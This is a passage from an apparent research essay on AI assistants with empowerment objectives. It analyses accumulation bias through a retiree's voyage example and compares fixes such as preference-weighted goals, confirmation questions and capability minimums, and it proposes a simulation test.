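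A reward like this can give value to the voyage itself. Suppose the voyage is worth 50 points to her and leaves her with one bit less in every later month. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the discounted loss is 99 bits, so the assistant recommends sailing if each bit is worth less than about 0.505 points. At 0.999, the loss is 999 bits and the limit falls to about 0.05 points. If each bit is worth 0.2 points, the assistant therefore recommends the voyage at a discount factor of 0.99 but not at 0.999.

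The advice also changes abruptly as the weight increases. At a discount factor of 0.99, waiting a month loses her half a point and keeps one bit for another month. The assistant tells her to go now if the weight is 0.50, but to wait this month and every month after if it is 0.51.

Somebody has to choose the weight. Du and colleagues point out that people and cultures may differ in how much autonomy they want, so a single weight set by a company would suit some users badly. The woman could set it herself, but few people know how much they value a small gain in empowerment. She could instead answer questions about trade-offs, such as whether she would give up a month's pay for a month at sea, but the assistant would then be learning what she wants.

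The assistant would need to learn this anyway, because the weight is useless unless the assistant knows that the voyage is worth 50 points to her. If the voyage were worth only 10 points to another woman, a weight of 0.2 would correctly keep her at home at the shorter horizon, but only if the assistant knew that value.

Cannell thought short-term wants would be much easier to model than long-term ones. That is plausible for meals, since an assistant can see which ones a person orders again. But he would leave long-term wants to the empowerment objective, which assigns no value to a long-planned voyage.

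Zhao also raised the possibility of an assistant that switches between two modes. It would normally build options for the person, but once it detected that she meant to commit herself, it would infer her goal and help her with it. He doubted this would work well.

There is some support for switching in the opposite direction, from goal inference to empowerment. Du and colleagues note that when their robot had blocked the person's goal, it would have moved the block away if it had switched to empowerment. A robot can tell that a person is stuck more easily than it can tell that she has made up her mind.

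### Weighting goals by what she probably wants

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course in their conclusion. They would replace the equal sum over possible goals in their power metric with an average that depends on the assistant's changing beliefs about which goals she has. With $\zeta$ set to 2, this gives

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g p_g \, C_g^{\,2}$$

where $p_g$ is how likely the assistant thinks it is that she has goal $g$. If it considers all goals equally likely, it ranks situations as before. If it is certain of one goal, only her chance of attaining that goal matters, and it becomes an ordinary assistant. Designers could choose a point between these extremes by changing how fast it learns and forgets.

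Suppose her savings could pay for any one of eight aims next year, and $\gamma_h$ is 0.9 a year. While she waits, her capability for each aim is 0.9, so the sum is 0.81 whatever the assistant believes. Once she has sailed, she has attained one aim and cannot afford the others. The sum then equals $p$, the probability the assistant gives to the voyage being what she wanted. If the assistant thinks all eight aims are equally likely, $p$ is 0.125, so it prefers that she wait. It prefers the voyage once $p$ exceeds 0.81.

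This change gives the voyage value because she wants it. A year in an airport lounge would still score close to zero, because the assistant would think it unlikely that she wanted it. The designer still has to list the goal as *having spent* a year at sea, so that the voyage keeps counting after it ends.

Greater patience, meaning a higher $\gamma_h$, raises how sure the assistant must be before it prefers the voyage. With a $\gamma_h$ of 0.99, waiting scores 0.98, so the assistant must be 98 percent sure.

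Suppose that in a given month 90 percent of people with this aim would ask for the voyage, and so would 5 percent of people without it. One request raises the assistant's belief that she has the aim from 12.5 to 72 percent, and a second, independent request raises it to 97.9 percent. Two requests are therefore enough if $\gamma_h$ is 0.9, but not quite enough if it is 0.99.

How quickly the assistant forgets also matters. If its belief moves a tenth of the way back toward 12.5 percent each month that she says nothing, it drops below 81 percent in the third month. She would have to keep mentioning a voyage she had wanted for twenty years. But an assistant that never forgot might still act on a wish she had dropped.

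This approach brings back the problem that goal-agnostic assistance was meant to avoid. If the voyage is missing from the assistant's list of goals, repeated requests won't add it. But the objection that there are too many possible goals looks weaker than it did in 2020. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies an assistant that helps build structures in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of about $10^{400}$. Some help, such as digging a foundation, requires knowing very little about the plan. However, every goal in this game is an arrangement of blocks, so a computer can count how many blocks are still wrong, and there is no comparable count for a human life.

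*Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly proposes that the less confident an assistant is about what a person wants, the more it should favor keeping her options open. It also proposes limiting how far an assistant may shift someone's preferences, both at each step and in total, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. An assistant that talked her out of the voyage every month would eventually reach the total limit.

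The limit could also keep someone in a bad habit. The paper acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention does not suit problems such as addiction, where a person's preferences would develop badly without help. Someone who would hoard her savings without an assistant is in a similar position, because the limit would restrict how much an assistant could encourage her to enjoy them.

### Asking again before acting

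In Heitzig and Potham's confirmation example, a person who gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time wants one of two things, A or B. The assistant commits in advance to acting after a certain number of matching orders. If she contradicts herself along the way, they start again. With a $\gamma_h$ of 0.99 for each order, their formula gives these capabilities:

| Orders required | Chance of getting what she wants, reduced for delay |
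|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |
| 5 | 0.920 |

The assistant asks only once because two orders are best. If it acted on one order, she would get the wrong thing one time in ten. Requiring two lowers that chance to 1 in 100 in a given round, because she would have to make the same mistake twice. A third order would prevent few further mistakes and take longer. If she made mistakes only 1 percent of the time, the assistant would act on her first order. If delay mattered less to her, with a $\gamma_h$ of 0.999, it would require three.

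The promise to obey depends on the assistant binding itself in advance and on the proof's assumption that $\gamma_r = 0$, which means the assistant considers only her power at the start. An assistant that added up her power over time would have a reason to require more orders, even though this would be a nuisance for her. Suppose the act leaves her with nothing more to choose. With two orders required, she gives about 2.4 on average before the act happens, and with five she gives about 8.5. She has most of a bit of power throughout, so requiring five orders raises the total from roughly 2 bits to 6.

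It seems reasonable to ask someone who wants to retire one extra question, since she may not be able to get her job back. But the model treats errors as random slips, like pressing the wrong button, and hesitation about retirement isn't random in that way. If she is nervous but has good reasons to stop working, another "Are you sure?" may make her postpone a decision she would have been glad she made.

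Everyday spending is a bigger problem. She can usually reverse a transfer into savings, but she can't return a dinner she has eaten. An assistant that asked her to confirm only irreversible acts would question her dinners but not her transfers. Even if it always obeyed in the end, spending would take more effort than saving.

People do like some confirmation. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise AI agents on tasks with many steps. Checking at chosen points along the way cut the time by 13.54 percent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. One of eight people interviewed earlier said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step. However, these checks caught the agent's mistakes, and people may have less patience with an assistant that keeps checking for the user's mistakes.

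Confirmation also gives no value to what she does after the assistant obeys. It makes her more likely to get the trip she ordered, but the assistant still has no reason to suggest a trip.

### A minimum, with the rest left to her

Another approach is to protect a minimum of options and leave everything above it to the person. If the voyage would leave her enough to live on, the assistant would help her book it. If not, it would warn her or look for a cheaper boat. Above the minimum, more options would add nothing to the score, so the assistant would have no reason to prefer the nursing course.

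Heitzig and Potham's idea of using long-run power as a limit is similar, but the versions they describe set the limit at or near the present level. For a single retiree, a rule that her power must not fall would forbid most withdrawals from her savings.

A lower minimum would leave her much freer. Suppose her options are proportional to her money, so that losing half of it lowers her empowerment by one bit. If she has $400,000 and the minimum is three bits below her present level, she can spend $350,000 before she reaches it.

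The minimum has to be a point where the score stops rising. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives extra protection to a person's last bit of power, but every further bit still raises the score, so an assistant with this objective would keep favoring accumulation long after she was safe.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, whose work inspired Heitzig and Potham's metric, distinguishes between "functionings" and "capability". Functionings are the things a person actually does or is, such as traveling or being well fed. Her capability is the set of valuable functionings she could really achieve. Someone who is fasting may be as badly nourished as someone who is starving, but the person who is fasting could eat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives this as a reason to judge how people are doing by both capability and functionings.

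A retiree with a million dollars has the opposite problem if her assistant always finds a reason to wait. She could travel but never does. An empowerment measure would count her as doing well, while a measure that included functionings (what a person actually does and is) would show that she is missing out on travel.

Sen's capability also depends on how good the lives open to a person are, rather than on the number of options. A tenth brand of washing powder matters much less than the right to vote. Getting rid of malaria in a region increases people's capability without giving them more options, because the lives open to them are better. A minimum measured in bits wouldn't capture this, since a person could have plenty of bits from a choice of television channels and nothing to eat.

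Sen also writes of "basic capabilities", such as adequate nutrition, health, education and shelter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), they matter mainly for setting the cutoff for poverty and deprivation. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum goes further and lists central capabilities that a country's constitution should guarantee to everyone up to a threshold. An assistant could protect the capabilities on a similar list. Sen objects to philosophers drawing up such a list and thinks the people concerned should decide through public discussion, so he would presumably object to a software company doing so too.

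Any fixed minimum would suit some people badly. A woman of ninety needs smaller reserves than a woman of forty, and a novice entering a religious order may want to give everything away. The designer could let people waive the minimum, but those who most needed protection might waive it too. Accumulation bias would still affect anyone already below the minimum, because the assistant would still rank every purchase by the options it removed.

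### A test with simulated lives

Nobody appears to have compared these repairs. A simulation could do so with little effort. Each simulated person would live from age 20 to 80 and divide every year between work, study and leisure, and her income between spending and saving. Study would raise her later pay. Leisure and spending would bring enjoyment in the year they happened.

The researchers would decide how much each person enjoyed each thing, so they could calculate her best possible life. The assistant would never see these figures, but the person could make requests. With 60 ages, 20 levels of savings, 5 levels of training, good or poor health, and a main aim either attained or not, the model would have 24,000 possible states. A computer could calculate the scores exactly, so bad estimates of empowerment could not explain the results, as they may have in the Overcooked kitchens. Because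 people only get older, the model would also meet Heitzig and Potham's condition that it never return to an earlier state.

The people would come in pairs, identical except for their main aim. One would want a year at sea and the other a nursing qualification, and both aims would cost the same and bring the same enjoyment. The researchers would measure what share of their best possible lifetime enjoyment each person got. If the would-be nurse got a larger share than the would-be sailor, and the gap was wider than it would be without an assistant, that would be accumulation bias. A successful repair would close the gap by raising the sailor's share without lowering the nurse's.

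Each version of the assistant would advise the same pairs. The researchers would record both what it recommended and what people enjoyed, because people's outcomes may not reflect the quality of advice they ignore. Some simulated people would follow all the advice and others half of it. Without help, some would save too little and others too much. The researchers would also record the money left at age 80, the number of confirmation questions, and the years anyone spent without enough to live on.

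Tests should also vary the designer's choices, including the weight on empowerment, the speed of forgetting and the level of the minimum. A repair that worked only with carefully chosen settings would be hard to trust with real people. One version of the test should leave the year at sea off the assistant's list of goals.

The comparison should include an assistant that ignores empowerment and helps with whatever the person asks for. It would probably work well for people who know what they want and badly for those who ask for things they later regret. If none of the repaired versions did better overall than this assistant, there would be little reason to give an assistant an empowerment objective.
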